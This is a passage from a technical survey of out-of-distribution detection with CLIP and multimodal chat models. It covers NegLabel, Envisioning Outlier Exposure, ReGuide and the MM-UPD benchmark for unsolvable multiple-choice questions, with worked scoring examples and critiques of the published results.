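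NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, adds thousands of names from WordNet, a large database of English words. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, write its score as

S(x) = Σ_known exp(sᵢ/τ) / [Σ_known exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ_outside exp(s_j/τ)].

The score is the total softmax probability of the known classes, so a photograph of a dog and a cat does not score lower for matching two known names.

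If the added name is "aeroplane" and the aeroplane photograph has a similarity of 0.29 to it, the photograph's score at τ = 0.01 is about 0.0006, compared with 0.576 under MCM. If the dog photograph has a similarity of only 0.18 to "aeroplane", its score stays above 0.9999. But a name that is too similar to the task's classes penalizes normal images. If the added name were "wolf" and the dog photograph had a similarity of 0.29 to it, the dog photograph's score would fall to 0.73.

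NegLabel therefore selects words that are far from the known classes. *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Chen and Wu, 2025) describes the procedure. For each candidate word, the program computes the similarity between its text vector and that of every known class name. It takes a chosen quantile of these similarities as the word's closeness to the task and keeps the words with the lowest values. A quantile is less sensitive than the maximum to one unusual class name, but it can also admit an unsuitable word. With the 95% quantile and 1,000 classes, the program would ignore the 50 or so closest names, so an unusual synonym of a single class could pass.

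NegLabel outperformed MCM on the same ImageNet test by adding 10,000 names and no images. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.21%, compared with 90.82% for MCM, and an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 43.93%.

Adding every available word makes detection worse. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, report that a detector with a large unprocessed list rejects most normal images, because the list contains synonyms of the known classes and its size takes probability away from them. The loss of probability depends on temperature. Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.15 to each of 10,000 outside names. Together, these names receive only about 0.3% of the softmax at τ = 0.01, but more than 99.9% at τ = 1.

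To fix this, Ding and Pang group the outside names into clusters and use each cluster's centre in place of its members. They then discard any centre too close to a known class. The remaining centres can be so far from the known classes that they don't help with images that resemble those classes, so Ding and Pang add artificial points between the centres and known classes at the edge of the task.

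Lee and colleagues' 2025 method searches all of WordNet for words, whereas NegLabel considers only certain categories of nouns and adjectives. A language model first groups the known classes into broader categories, such as "dog" for a list of breeds, and describes a typical background for each. The method subtracts the background's text vector from the category's, which leaves mostly the object itself, and selects words far from the result. This stops a cluster of similar classes, like the many dog breeds in ImageNet, from having too much influence on the selection.

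In the best cases across several benchmarks, they report a 2.9% gain in AUROC and a 12.6% reduction in FPR95. Their highest results, including an AUROC of 97.67% on ImageNet, come from a version tuned on a few labelled images per class. That version also crops pieces from the normal images and treats those least similar to the class name as abnormal examples, so it again relies on a small reference set of images.

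### Names suggested by a language model

Most names in a word list are of things nobody would confuse with the known classes. For a task that includes horses, the useful names are those of things that look like horses. Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE) uses a language model to generate such names. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and gave it only the names of the known classes.

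They wrote three prompts for different kinds of abnormal images. For far-OOD images, the language model groups the known classes into broad categories and lists unrelated things that look like them. For near-OOD images, it names three visually similar things for each class. For tasks such as telling bird species apart, it lists other species. The score compares the best known match with the best outside match:

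S_EOE(x) = max_known p_i − 0.25 max_outside p_j,

where p is the softmax over all the names, at a temperature of 1. In the example, with "aeroplane" as the only outside name, the dog photograph scores 0.210 and the aeroplane photograph 0.179. The gap between them is 0.030, compared with 0.018 under MCM.

The names a language model suggests can help even when they don't include the correct one. In one experiment the abnormal images included steam locomotives. The model had not listed "steam locomotive", but it had listed "submarine", which matched the locomotives better than any of the known classes did. The names did need some visual connection to the task, though. In a ten-class test, when Cao and colleagues asked the model for similar-looking things, FPR95 was 4.2%, compared with 5.0% for plain MCM. When they asked for unrelated or visually dissimilar things, it was 5.3%, no better than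 plain MCM.

They also tested CLIP with the real names of the abnormal classes, which a user would not have. This gives an idea of how much a better list of names could help.

| Normal and abnormal images | MCM | EOE | Real abnormal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and photographs of places | 44.71 | 30.16 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet and textures | 57.85 | 57.53 | 24.29 |
| Two small subsets of ImageNet with similar classes | 11.20 | 9.07 | 0.20 |
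| Two halves of a bird, car, food or pet collection | 68.72 | 60.52 | 40.01 |

The figures are FPR95 in per cent, and the last two rows are averages over several pairs of image sets. EOE hardly helps with textures, probably because a list of objects does not describe surfaces such as stripes. NegLabel, which also uses adjectives, had an FPR95 of 43.56% on textures. In the last row, the error rate is 40% even with the correct names. A better list could not fix those errors, because CLIP often fails to tell one species or car model from another.

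EOE also needs a language model that knows the classes in the task, which it may not if they are new or very specialized. The user must choose a prompt, and so needs some idea of whether the abnormal images will be near-OOD or far-OOD. When Cao and colleagues used the far-OOD prompt for every task, EOE still beat MCM in most cases. Another approach is to show the image to a chat model and let it suggest class names, but then the suggestions change with every input.

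### Sensitivity to wording

When text replaces the reference images, the choice of words affects the detector. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* tests a detector that adds general descriptions like "an unrelated object" to the class names, with as many descriptions as classes. The detector had an AUROC of 92.62% on ImageNet. It was robust to ordinary image noise, but rewording the prompts changed the results noticeably, and corrupting the text made them worse.

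The paper credits the resistance to noise to CLIP's image vectors, which capture the content of a picture more than its exact pixels. Class names provide less information, since a name may be only one or two words long and a word such as "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

Ming and colleagues had already found in 2022 that wording had a moderate effect. Averaging the text vectors of five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a dog" and "a photo of many dogs", lowered the FPR95 of a larger CLIP model on ImageNet from 38.17% to 35.23%. A set of 80 templates did slightly worse than the five. NegLabel uses the template "The nice ⟨label⟩.", which is hard to justify except by its results.

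A user cannot easily repeat that kind of choice, because finding the wording that best detects abnormal images requires abnormal images to test on. Any change of wording also shifts the similarities, so the user has to set the threshold again.

### Why text is an imperfect substitute for images

Hu and colleagues (ICML 2026) raise a more basic objection to class names. They argue that the text vector of a class name is a poor substitute for the vector that would best represent the class among images, however carefully the user words the prompt. Earlier work had found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap.

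Their argument starts from an ideal case with labelled images. Suppose one learns a vector w_c for each class c by training it to classify image vectors zᵢ. The best w_c, before scaling to length one, is

Σ_{i in c} (1 − π_ic) zᵢ − Σ_{i not in c} π_ic zᵢ,

where π_ic is the probability that the trained classifier assigns to class c for image i. Images of the class pull the vector towards them, and images that the classifier might confuse with the class push it away. The result is a weighted sum of image vectors, so it lies in the subspace that the image vectors span. A text vector need not lie in that subspace. If r_c is the text vector and P(r_c) is its projection onto the subspace, then

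Σ_c ‖r_c − w_c‖² ≥ Σ_c 2(1 − ‖P(r_c)‖).

A text vector whose projection has length 0.8, for instance, is at a squared distance of at least 0.4 from the ideal vector.

The theorem is correct but probably has little relevance to real data. CLIP's vectors have 512 components in this version, so 512 linearly independent image vectors span the whole space. No part of any text vector would then lie outside it, and the lower bound would be zero. Even if the image vectors did lie in a smaller subspace, the part of the text vector outside it would have a dot product of zero with every image vector, so it would affect the scores only by shortening the part inside. Text vectors may still be badly placed within the subspace, but only experiments can show how much this matters.

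The experiments are more convincing. The method of Hu and colleagues starts with the text vectors of the known classes and NegLabel's 10,000 outside names, and adjusts them as test images arrive:

1. It computes the NegLabel score of the new image.
2. If the score is at least 0.95, it treats the image as normal and adjusts the vectors of the known classes, using CLIP's own class probabilities as provisional labels.
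3. If the score is at most 0.05, it treats the image as abnormal and adjusts the outside vectors in the same way.
4. If the score lies in between, it leaves all the vectors unchanged.
5. It then scores the image again with the current vectors.

On the ImageNet test with four abnormal sets, this raised AUROC from NegLabel's 94.21% to 97.75% and lowered FPR95 from 25.40% to 12.79%. AdaNeg, an earlier method that stores features of test images to improve the outside vectors, had an FPR95 of 18.92% when combined with NegLabel.

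The next table gives AUROC figures for the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet as the normal data. The first two rows are classifier results from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Hu and colleagues.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Material from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | Labelled training images |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | Labelled training images |
| MCM | 60.11 | 84.77 | Class names |
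| NegLabel | 75.18 | 94.85 | Class names, with outside names chosen to suit them |
| Hu and colleagues | 85.80 | 97.67 | The same names and unlabelled test images |

The rows differ in both model and scoring rule, so they do not isolate the effect of the reference material. Still, MCM's near-OOD result is far below that of the simplest score on a classifier trained on ImageNet images. The names "dog" and "cat" seem to give CLIP too little information to distinguish these animals from similar ones. Adding thousands of outside names closes most of the gap, and using real images from the test raises the result by another ten points.

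Those images are a reference set, although the user doesn't have to collect or label them in advance. The first image is compared only with text vectors, and later ones benefit from the images before them. The test conditions also help because abnormal images are common. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images and most of the abnormal sets have about 10,000, so if the two are mixed, about one image in six is abnormal. A system that receives one abnormal image in a thousand would have much less to learn from.

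Hu and colleagues also prove that the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed vectors as more images arrive. This guarantee concerns the provisional labels, so the adjustment can still reinforce a mistake if CLIP confidently mislabels a certain kind of image.

### What class names still require

Classical detection uses normal images to train a classifier for the task, estimate class means, store training features and set the threshold. MCM and its successors need them only to set the threshold. A user who has no normal images can still rank inputs from most to least suspicious, but can't tell what share of normal inputs a given threshold would reject.

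All these methods also require the user to provide a closed list of classes. NegLabel and EOE still need this list because they choose outside names by comparing them with the known ones. The list is easy to write for tasks such as sorting pets or recognizing products in a shop. It also specifies what the user wants more clearly than a folder of images does, since the images may share accidental regularities such as the same background.

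Free-form questions to a large vision-language model come with no list of class names. A household assistant may have to answer questions about objects, colours, positions, written text or what someone is doing, and the right answer can be a whole sentence. If CLIP were given a list of household scenes, the detector would judge only whether the picture shows a household.

The MCM score does not depend on the user's question. For a photograph of a kitchen, MCM gives the same score whether the user asks "What colour is the kettle?" or "What is in the closed cupboard?", although only the first may be answerable from the picture. CLIP can help detect unanswerable questions if its text encoder receives the question instead of a class name, but the score then measures how well the text and the image match, not whether the image belongs to a known class.

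## Chat models asked to reject images outside a given list

CLIP can only compare a picture with names, but a chat model that accepts images can also follow instructions. A user can therefore list the classes and ask the model to report when a picture belongs to none of them. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. These models are now old, so their results are a poor guide to how well current systems perform. The study is still the most detailed one of detection scores that the model writes as numbers in its reply.

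### The prompt and the score

The normal images came from ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The prompt lists the 200 class names and adds a rejection option, "none of these classes". It asks the model to choose one of the 201 options and state a confidence between 0 and 100 for each. The confidences don't have to add up to 100, because Kim and colleagues got better replies without that rule.

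When the prompt had no rejection option, models often answered an image from outside the list with an unlisted name, such as the object's real name. These answers were sensible but gave the detector no number to use. The prompt also contains two sample replies, one naming a listed class and one rejecting the image. When given only one sample, models tended to copy it regardless of the image.

The prompt tells the model to choose "none of these classes" if no listed class fits or if it is unsure. The model can therefore choose it both for a badly blurred image of a dog, which is a listed class, and for a clear image of an aeroplane, which is not.

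If c_i is the stated confidence for class i, the score at a temperature of 1 is

S(x) = max_listed exp(c_i) / [exp(c_none) + Σ_listed exp(c_j)].

This is the softmax score used with CLIP, with stated confidences in place of similarities. For a photograph of a bald eagle, GPT-4o gave 98.75 to "bald eagle", 1 to "vulture" and 0.25 to the rejection option, so the score is almost exactly 1. For a photograph of a centipede, it gave 40 to "centipede", 45 to "snail" and 80 to the rejection option. The best listed class is 35 points behind, and the score is about e⁻³⁵, which is practically zero. (Centipedes were on the list, so this was a mistake.)

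The exponential removes most of the gradation from the replies, so in practice the score is close to a yes-or-no decision. For example, if a model gives "dog" 55 and the rejection option 45, the score is already 0.99995.

### Results for the models of 2024

Kim and colleagues sent each model 23,031 images, a quarter of the benchmark. The table gives percentages. SSB-Hard is one of two near-OOD collections, and iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, is one of three far-OOD collections. Kim and colleagues included OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP, for comparison.

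| Model | Valid replies | Accuracy on normal images | AUROC, SSB-Hard | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, all abnormal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.49 | 89.78 | 81.41 | 97.58 | 88.50 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.92 | 88.84 | 77.40 | 97.73 | 85.74 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 89.00 | 69.41 | 74.35 | 83.01 | 77.86 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.36 | 88.30 | 62.39 | 95.57 | 74.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.39 | 86.06 | 58.09 | 94.93 | 73.69 |
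| InternVL2-26B | 62.68 | 90.22 | 52.51 | 81.26 | 61.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 71.63 | 2.45 | 48.95 | 50.05 | 50.11 |
| OpenCLIP | 100.00 | 87.41 | 78.36 | 92.49 | 83.54 |

Only GPT-4o and Gemini beat OpenCLIP overall. Most of the models show a large performance gap between near-OOD and far-OOD images. For Claude, the gap is 37 points between the two collections shown. More than half of the abnormal images come from SSB-Hard, the hardest collection, so the overall figures mostly reflect performance on it.

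LLaVA-v1.6 failed because it rejected nearly everything. Shown a junco, a small bird that was on the list, it replied that the picture showed a bird and that birds were not among the 200 classes. InternVL2-26B had the highest accuracy on images of the listed classes but rarely used the rejection option, so recognising those classes well did not ensure that a model would reject other images.

InternVL2-26B did far better with a shorter list, reaching an AUROC of 96.66% when the normal images came from CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues attribute such gains partly to CIFAR-10 having only ten classes, which are also broader.

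The order of the class names also affected the results. Kim and colleagues sorted the 200 classes into groups such as birds and vehicles, and for each normal image they moved the group with the right answer to the start or the end of the list. InternVL2-26B's accuracy and AUROC were higher with the right group first, and lower with it last or with a random order. A user can't exploit this without already knowing the answer, but two users with the same classes could get different results by listing them in a different order. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because captions in the model's training data usually name the main object early, which is plausible but untested.

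### Why so many error rates were exactly 100%

Four of the open models in the table differ widely in AUROC, yet three of them have an FPR95 of 100% on every collection. This is because their scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, with the models typically giving 100 to one option and 0 to all the others.

With only two possible scores, the AUROC has a simple form. Let a be the share of normal images that the model accepts and r the share of abnormal images that it rejects. A normal image outscores an abnormal one with probability ar. The two tie with probability a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r, and ties count half, so

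AUROC = ar + ½[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r] = (a + r)/2.

FPR95 changes much more abruptly. It is 1 − r if a is at least 95%, but 100% if a is even slightly lower, because the threshold must then drop to zero to accept enough normal images, and at zero every abnormal image is accepted too.

On a smaller sample of the same benchmark, InternVL2-76B rejected 55.54% of the abnormal images and had an AUROC of 75.30%, so by the formula it accepted 95.06% of the normal ones (366 of 385). Its FPR95 was 44.46%, but rejecting one more normal image would have raised it to 100%. On the larger sample it was 100%, although the AUROC was only about one point lower. For models that answer in this way, FPR95 is close to meaningless without the number of normal images the model rejected.

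Without reference data, a yes-or-no score is easier to use than CLIP's similarities because "none of these classes" is already a decision. The user can act on it from the first picture without setting a threshold, although its error rate is still unknown.

### Replies that the study left out

The results are seriously limited because they cover only valid replies, meaning those that followed the required format and rules. GPT-4o gave 3,342 invalid replies, about one in seven, of which 3,225 were messages that it could not identify or help with the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often named a class that wasn't on the list, and Gemini often chose one class while giving another the highest confidence. Kim and colleagues dropped an eighth model, Qwen-VL-Chat, because fewer than 1% of its replies were valid.

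Some of GPT-4o's refusals were unrelated to the list. SSB-Hard includes pictures of underwear and Uzi submachine guns, and all three commercial models declined to classify such images.

If a working system treats these replies as rejections, and they are spread evenly over the image collections, as Kim and colleagues report, GPT-4o can accept at most about 85% of normal images. No threshold would reach the 95% that FPR95 requires. If the system accepts those images instead, it lets in about one in seven abnormal images without checking them.

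To check whether the models had gained by skipping different images, Kim and colleagues compared seven chat models on the 5,707 images for which all of them gave valid replies. On these images, GPT-4o's AUROC was 86.44%, Gemini's 82.09% and OpenCLIP's 81.69%. These three kept their order, but Gemini's lead over OpenCLIP was smaller. This makes the ranking more credible but doesn't show how a detector would perform on the images that produced no usable answer.

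### ReGuide: letting the model name the alternatives

InternVL2-26B could often describe an abnormal image well and still put it in a listed class. It labelled a photograph of a spider "spider web", for example, because a web was visible and "spider web" was on the list. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on matching pairs of images and text, or later training to follow instructions, makes models reluctant to go outside the options in the prompt. Their remedy, Reflexive Guidance or ReGuide, puts better options in the prompt. It has two stages:

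1. The model sees the image and suggests 20 class names that look similar to it and 20 that look dissimilar or come from other domains. The prompt forbids the names already on the list, and a program removes any exact matches that slip through.
2. The model sees the image again with the 200 listed classes, the suggested names and "none of these classes", and states a confidence for each. The score is still the highest softmax value among the 200 listed classes, but the suggested names now compete with them.

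When an image is abnormal, ReGuide's suggestions can include its correct class name. One picture of a doughnut was assigned to the listed class "bagel" without ReGuide and to "chocolate dipped donut" with it. NegLabel and Envisioning Outlier Exposure also add names from outside the list, but they choose them based on the class list, so the alternatives are the same for every image.

The similar names probably provide most of the benefit. In the published examples, GPT-4o suggests nearly the same dissimilar names for every picture, often umbrellas, bicycles, refrigerators and telescopes.

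To save money, Kim and colleagues tested ReGuide on only 5% of the benchmark (4,170 images, 400 of them normal). FPR90 in the table is like FPR95, but with 90% of normal images accepted. Each cell shows the percentage without ReGuide, then with it.

| Model | AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.11 → 93.19 | 73.12 → 10.24 | 73.12 → 10.27 | 61.01 → 86.14 |
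| InternVL2-76B | 75.30 → 90.60 | 44.46 → 8.92 | 44.46 → 64.36 | 97.26 → 95.80 |
| GPT-4o | 89.85 → 94.61 | 15.62 → 4.02 | 19.34 → 25.66 | 87.58 → 79.57 |

The very large gain for InternVL2-26B came from using the picture. When Kim and colleagues gave the same model extra names that GPT-4o had suggested from the class list alone, its AUROC rose only to 65.88%. The model could evidently already recognise many abnormal images and mainly lacked specific names for them.

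GPT-4o improved mostly in near-OOD detection. Its AUROC rose from 82.28% to 92.56% on SSB-Hard but fell by about one point on two of the three far-OOD datasets.

On the 1,430 images for which every model gave valid replies both with and without ReGuide, GPT-4o's AUROC still rose from 88.62% to 93.90%, so these gains don't come from dropping images with invalid replies. But its FPR95 got much worse, rising from 19.50% to 36.61%. Its accuracy on normal images also fell slightly, from 93.85% to 92.18%, whereas the main results show a small increase. Kim and colleagues speculate that comparing similar names helps models classify normal images, but GPT-4o's increase in the main results may only reflect which replies were valid.

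The method takes a lot of computation for what it does. Even without ReGuide, a reply is about 1,900 tokens long, because the model writes out 201 confidences. ReGuide increased the estimated computation for InternVL2-76B by 14%, assuming the system processes the image only once. It raised the cost of running GPT-4o on the 4,170 images from $73 to $107.

### Whether bad labels explain the worse error rate

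Kim and colleagues attribute the higher FPR95 to a small number of normal images with ambiguous or wrong labels. For example, one image labelled "grand piano" shows only a piano's mechanism, and one labelled "bee" shows mostly a plant. A strong model suggests a name that fits such an image better than its official label, chooses that name with high confidence, and so gives the listed classes a score near zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that the increase is not a negative effect of ReGuide, citing the improvement in FPR90.

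With ReGuide, GPT-4o gave valid replies for only about 310 normal images. The FPR95 threshold can reject up to 5% of these, or about 16 images, so a handful of images could shift it.

ImageNet's labels are also poor enough to make the explanation plausible. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) scored the same answers to ImageNet pictures against the original labels and against corrected ones. The corrected labels raised accuracy on open-ended answers from 70.92% to 77.58% for GPT-4o and from 68.74% to 76.68% for Qwen3-VL, a newer open model. The test used a different selection of ImageNet pictures, but label problems on that scale could easily affect more than 5% of the normal images.

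The FPR90 result is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the troublesome pictures make up less than about 10% of the normal set. The result would be the same if GPT-4o were rejecting good pictures because one of its own suggestions sounded more precise.

The labels were also identical in both runs and only the extra names changed, so bad labels alone can't have raised FPR95. They matter because ReGuide's extra names give the model another class to choose when an image's label is bad. GPT-4o put one picture labelled "canoe" into "kayaking gear" with a confidence of 100. If there is a canoe anywhere in the picture, the user has lost an image that belongs to the task and could reasonably call that a detector error.

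The explanation probably identifies the images that cause the trouble, but it probably doesn't excuse the method. People could settle this by judging the rejected normal images without seeing the model's replies. It would not take long, since GPT-4o with ReGuide misclassified or rejected only about 26 normal images.

### Chat models that suggest names for CLIP

A design that needs less compute uses the chat model once, to write a list of names outside the given list, and then scores images with CLIP. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds pictures to the naming step. Its method, MM-OOD, uses the same score as Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE) and differs only in how it gets the names.

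For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD averages the CLIP vectors of all available images of a class and picks the image closest to the average. It gives this image and the class name to the chat model LLaVA-1.5, which suggests things that look similar but belong to other categories. The prompt includes a sample answer that lists "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for a husky.

Showing LLaVA a normal image didn't work for far-OOD detection, because the names it suggested stayed too close to the picture. Xu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 group the known classes into broad categories and LLaVA propose names outside them. The program selects the proposal least like the category, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws it. LLaVA then sees the drawing and suggests the final outside name.

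The near-OOD test used two small ImageNet subsets with similar classes, and each served in turn as the normal data. MM-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.51%, compared with 6.69% for EOE and 7.39% for Maximum Concept Matching (MCM).

MM-OOD's far-OOD gains are small. Over collections of birds, cars, food and pets, FPR95 averaged 1.43% for MM-OOD and 1.65% for EOE with the same number of outside names. CLIP's highest raw similarity, which uses no outside names, averaged 1.59%. On the bird collection, replacing LLaVA's suggestions with random dictionary words raised FPR95 from 3.90% to 4.30%, a small difference given that the method needs an image generator and two language models.

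With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the normal data, MM-OOD's AUROC averaged 83.40%, against 83.17% for EOE with names from LLaVA. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method scales. But Ming and colleagues had reported 90.77% for MCM in 2022 on the same four collections of abnormal images, so the suggested names seem to have made detection worse on this task. The problem may be LLaVA's names, since EOE beat MCM on ImageNet when Cao and colleagues took the names from GPT-3.5. Names from a newer chat model are not always better. On the food collection, Qwen2-VL's names gave a higher FPR95 than those from the older LLaVA-1.5.

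MM-OOD also needs more reference material than ReGuide. Its near-OOD branch uses labeled images of every known class, the kind of collection that class names were supposed to replace. As with EOE, users choose a branch based on the kind of abnormal image they expect. For users who don't know what to expect, Xu and colleagues suggest mixing names from the two branches in equal parts.

### Stated confidence in newer models

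No one seems to have published a rerun of ReGuide on the leading models of 2026, but some papers from that year test parts of the approach on Qwen3-VL, which is newer than any model in the original study.

Some models do answer outside the list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gave models a list of ImageNet classes to choose from. Depending on the group of images, Qwen3-VL answered with something else in 8.7% to 24.2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 3.4% to 16.4%. A user could treat an unlisted name as a rejection, but many of those rejections would be false alarms because the images came from ImageNet.

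Other work tries to make the stated numbers more informative. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to describe the image and state a confidence in that description, and then to reason and state a separate confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean,

Φ = 2 c_vis c_reas / (c_vis + c_reas).

With a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. High reasoning confidence therefore can't fully make up for low visual confidence. This is useful for detection because an abnormal image should lower the visual confidence first.

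However, these numbers may not depend on what the model has just written. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written description and reasoning and measured how much the probabilities of the different confidence values changed. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the visual confidence barely moved in about 64% to 73% of cases. After training with VL-Calibration, the share rose to about 70% to 79%. A stable number isn't necessarily wrong, since the model could be responding to the image directly, but a stated confidence of 90 doesn't necessarily reflect the explanation above it.

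A rejection option can also work without a class list. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) includes prompts that ask for the most specific label the model can justify and allow "None" if it can't give a correct one. One version lets the model use a broader label, such as "bird" for an unfamiliar species, before answering "None". These prompts need no reference material, but "None" means only that the model could not label the picture, which may still be within the user's task.

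## The MM-UPD test of mismatched images, questions and answer options

A model that rejects images outside a class list can still answer an unanswerable question, because the problem may be in the question or the answer options. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MM-UPD, a benchmark for this problem. It uses 2,095 multiple-choice questions with no correct answer to test whether an LVLM declines to pick an option.

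Miyai and colleagues presented a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2025. It covers 22 models, and the newest include GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current ones fail. The problem types and the scoring method matter more because later studies build on them.

### Fit between the parts of an input

In MM-UPD, an input counts as abnormal if its image, question and answer options don't fit one another. The test doesn't compare the input with anything external, whereas classical detectors compare an image with other images and CLIP-based detectors compare it with category names.

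One ordinary question about a hypothetical photograph of a dog lying on a beach can be turned into all three of the benchmark's problem types.

| Version | Image | Question | Options | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Dog on a beach | What is the dog lying on? | Sand, grass, snow, a sofa | Sand |
| Absent answer (AAD) | Dog on a beach | What is the dog lying on? | Grass, snow, a sofa | None of these |
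| Incompatible answer set (IASD) | Dog on a beach | What is the dog lying on? | Happy, sad, angry, afraid | None of these |
| Incompatible visual question (IVQD) | A bridge at night | What is the dog lying on? | Sand, grass, snow, a sofa | The question doesn't fit the image |

The final D in each abbreviation stands for "detection". In the AAD version, a model has to check every remaining option against the picture, because grass and snow are both reasonable things for a dog to lie on. In the IASD version, a model can detect the problem without the picture, because an emotion can't answer a question about a surface. In the IVQD version, the question and options fit each other, so a model needs the picture to detect the mismatch.

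A detector that scores only the image can't solve this test. The ordinary, AAD and IASD versions contain the same photograph, so they get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 50%. The IVQD images come from the same pool as the ordinary ones, so the detector has almost no basis for telling them apart either.

With this definition, deciding what counts as abnormal does not require a reference distribution. A model's ability to detect the mismatch and then decline to answer still depends on its training.

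### How the questions were made

MM-UPD takes its questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test with 1,164 questions about images, grouped by ability, such as reading text, locating objects or predicting what will happen next. Miyai and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer without the image. They gave GPT-4 only the text, and it answered 124 questions correctly in every order of the options. They found that 110 of these could be answered from the text. The other 14 seemed to need the image, and GPT-4 may have got them right from patterns such as how common certain answers are. The team removed all 124 and a few more that they found by hand, about 13% of the original questions.

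The team also removed questions about image quality, which either had two options or were too hard for the models even in their ordinary form. Some questions listed "Can't judge" as a wrong option. A model might choose it to mean that none of the other options was right, so the team reworded it to "Can't judge from the image due to the lack of image information".

Each AAD question is a multiple-choice question with the correct option deleted. Questions with only two options could not be used, because only one would remain. Questions were also removed if a remaining option was too close to the deleted one. For example, if the answer to a question about how people are related is "friends", "colleagues" may be just as defensible. This left 820 questions.

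The IASD set contains the 919 questions that remained after shuffling the option lists among the questions and removing any new pairing that happened to make sense. For instance, "Happiness" could pass as a caption for a picture of someone holding flowers.

IVQD needed the most care, because many questions suit almost any picture. "How many dogs are in this picture?" has an answer even if there are no dogs, and "Which mood does this image convey?" applies to nearly any image. The team excluded such questions, shuffled the images among the rest and checked the results, which left 356 questions covering 12 of the 18 abilities. Because this selection is narrower, a model's scores on the three problem types are not strictly comparable.

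Four team members checked the questions. Two reviewed each question independently, all four discussed disagreements, and the lead author verified the final set.

### Deciding whether a model has abstained

Models often choose an option because of its position, so MM-UPD rotates the options, as MMBench does. The model answers a four-option question four times, with the list shifted by one place each time, and passes only if it is right every time. A model that guesses at random passes 1/4⁴, or about 0.4%, of the time.

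Rotation also makes the abstention test stricter, because a model must abstain on every rotation of the options to pass. If a model had an 80% chance of abstaining each time it saw a three-option AAD question, and its three attempts were independent, it would pass only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time. Real attempts are surely not independent, but the published accuracy is still lower than the share of individual attempts on which a model abstains.

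If the reply is just an option letter, or a letter followed by its option, a simple program records the choice. GPT-4o-mini classifies the other replies by matching each one to a listed option, to a statement such as "I cannot answer", or, for AAD and IASD, to the correct answer missing from the options. To check this step, Miyai and colleagues labelled samples of 100 replies by hand, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs for 90% to 99% of the replies, depending on the problem type.

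For AAD and IASD, a reply that gives the missing answer counts as correct even if it never mentions that the options are wrong. One AAD question asks about the function of an object, with running, football and basketball as the options. InternVL2-40B replied that the object was a tennis racket used for playing tennis. GPT-4o replied that none of the options was correct and then mentioned tennis. Miyai and colleagues observe that open models tend to answer like InternVL2-40B and closed models like GPT-4o, and they consider GPT-4o's kind of reply better.

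The rule fairly tests whether the options misled the model, but it makes the score a less useful measure of detection. A person who reads "tennis" will see that it isn't on the list, but an automatic system that needs a warning would have to compare the reply with the options itself. A user of a class list could similarly treat an unlisted name as a rejection.

### Dual accuracy

Each unsolvable question is paired with its ordinary version. For AAD and IASD, this is the same question with its original options, and for IVQD it is the same question with its original image. Dual accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right:

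D = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢuᵢ,

where oᵢ is 1 if the model answers the ordinary version of pair i correctly and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is 1 if it abstains on the unsolvable version.

Suppose a model has the following results on ten pairs.

| | Pairs 1–4 | Pairs 5–8 | Pair 9 | Pair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unsolvable version | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

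Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on unsolvable questions is 50%, and its dual accuracy is 40%, because it gets both versions right only in the first four pairs. A model that always refuses gets all ten unsolvable versions right but no ordinary ones, so its dual accuracy is zero, although the average of its two accuracies is 50%. A model that always picks one of the options also has a dual accuracy of zero.

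One real model came close to refusing everything. When the prompt told CogVLM-17B how to respond if every option was wrong, it passed 92.3% of the AAD questions but only 5.4% of the ordinary ones. Its dual accuracy was 3.8%. (The first two figures are weighted averages of the results that Miyai and colleagues publish for each ability.)

Random refusal doesn't help either. A model that knew every answer but refused half the time at random would need to answer four rotations of an ordinary question and refuse three rotations of its AAD version. The probability of getting all seven right is 1/2⁷, or less than 1%.

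The overall accuracies on ordinary and unsolvable questions, o and u, determine only a range for dual accuracy, from o + u − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of o and u. In the example, the range is 30% to 50%.

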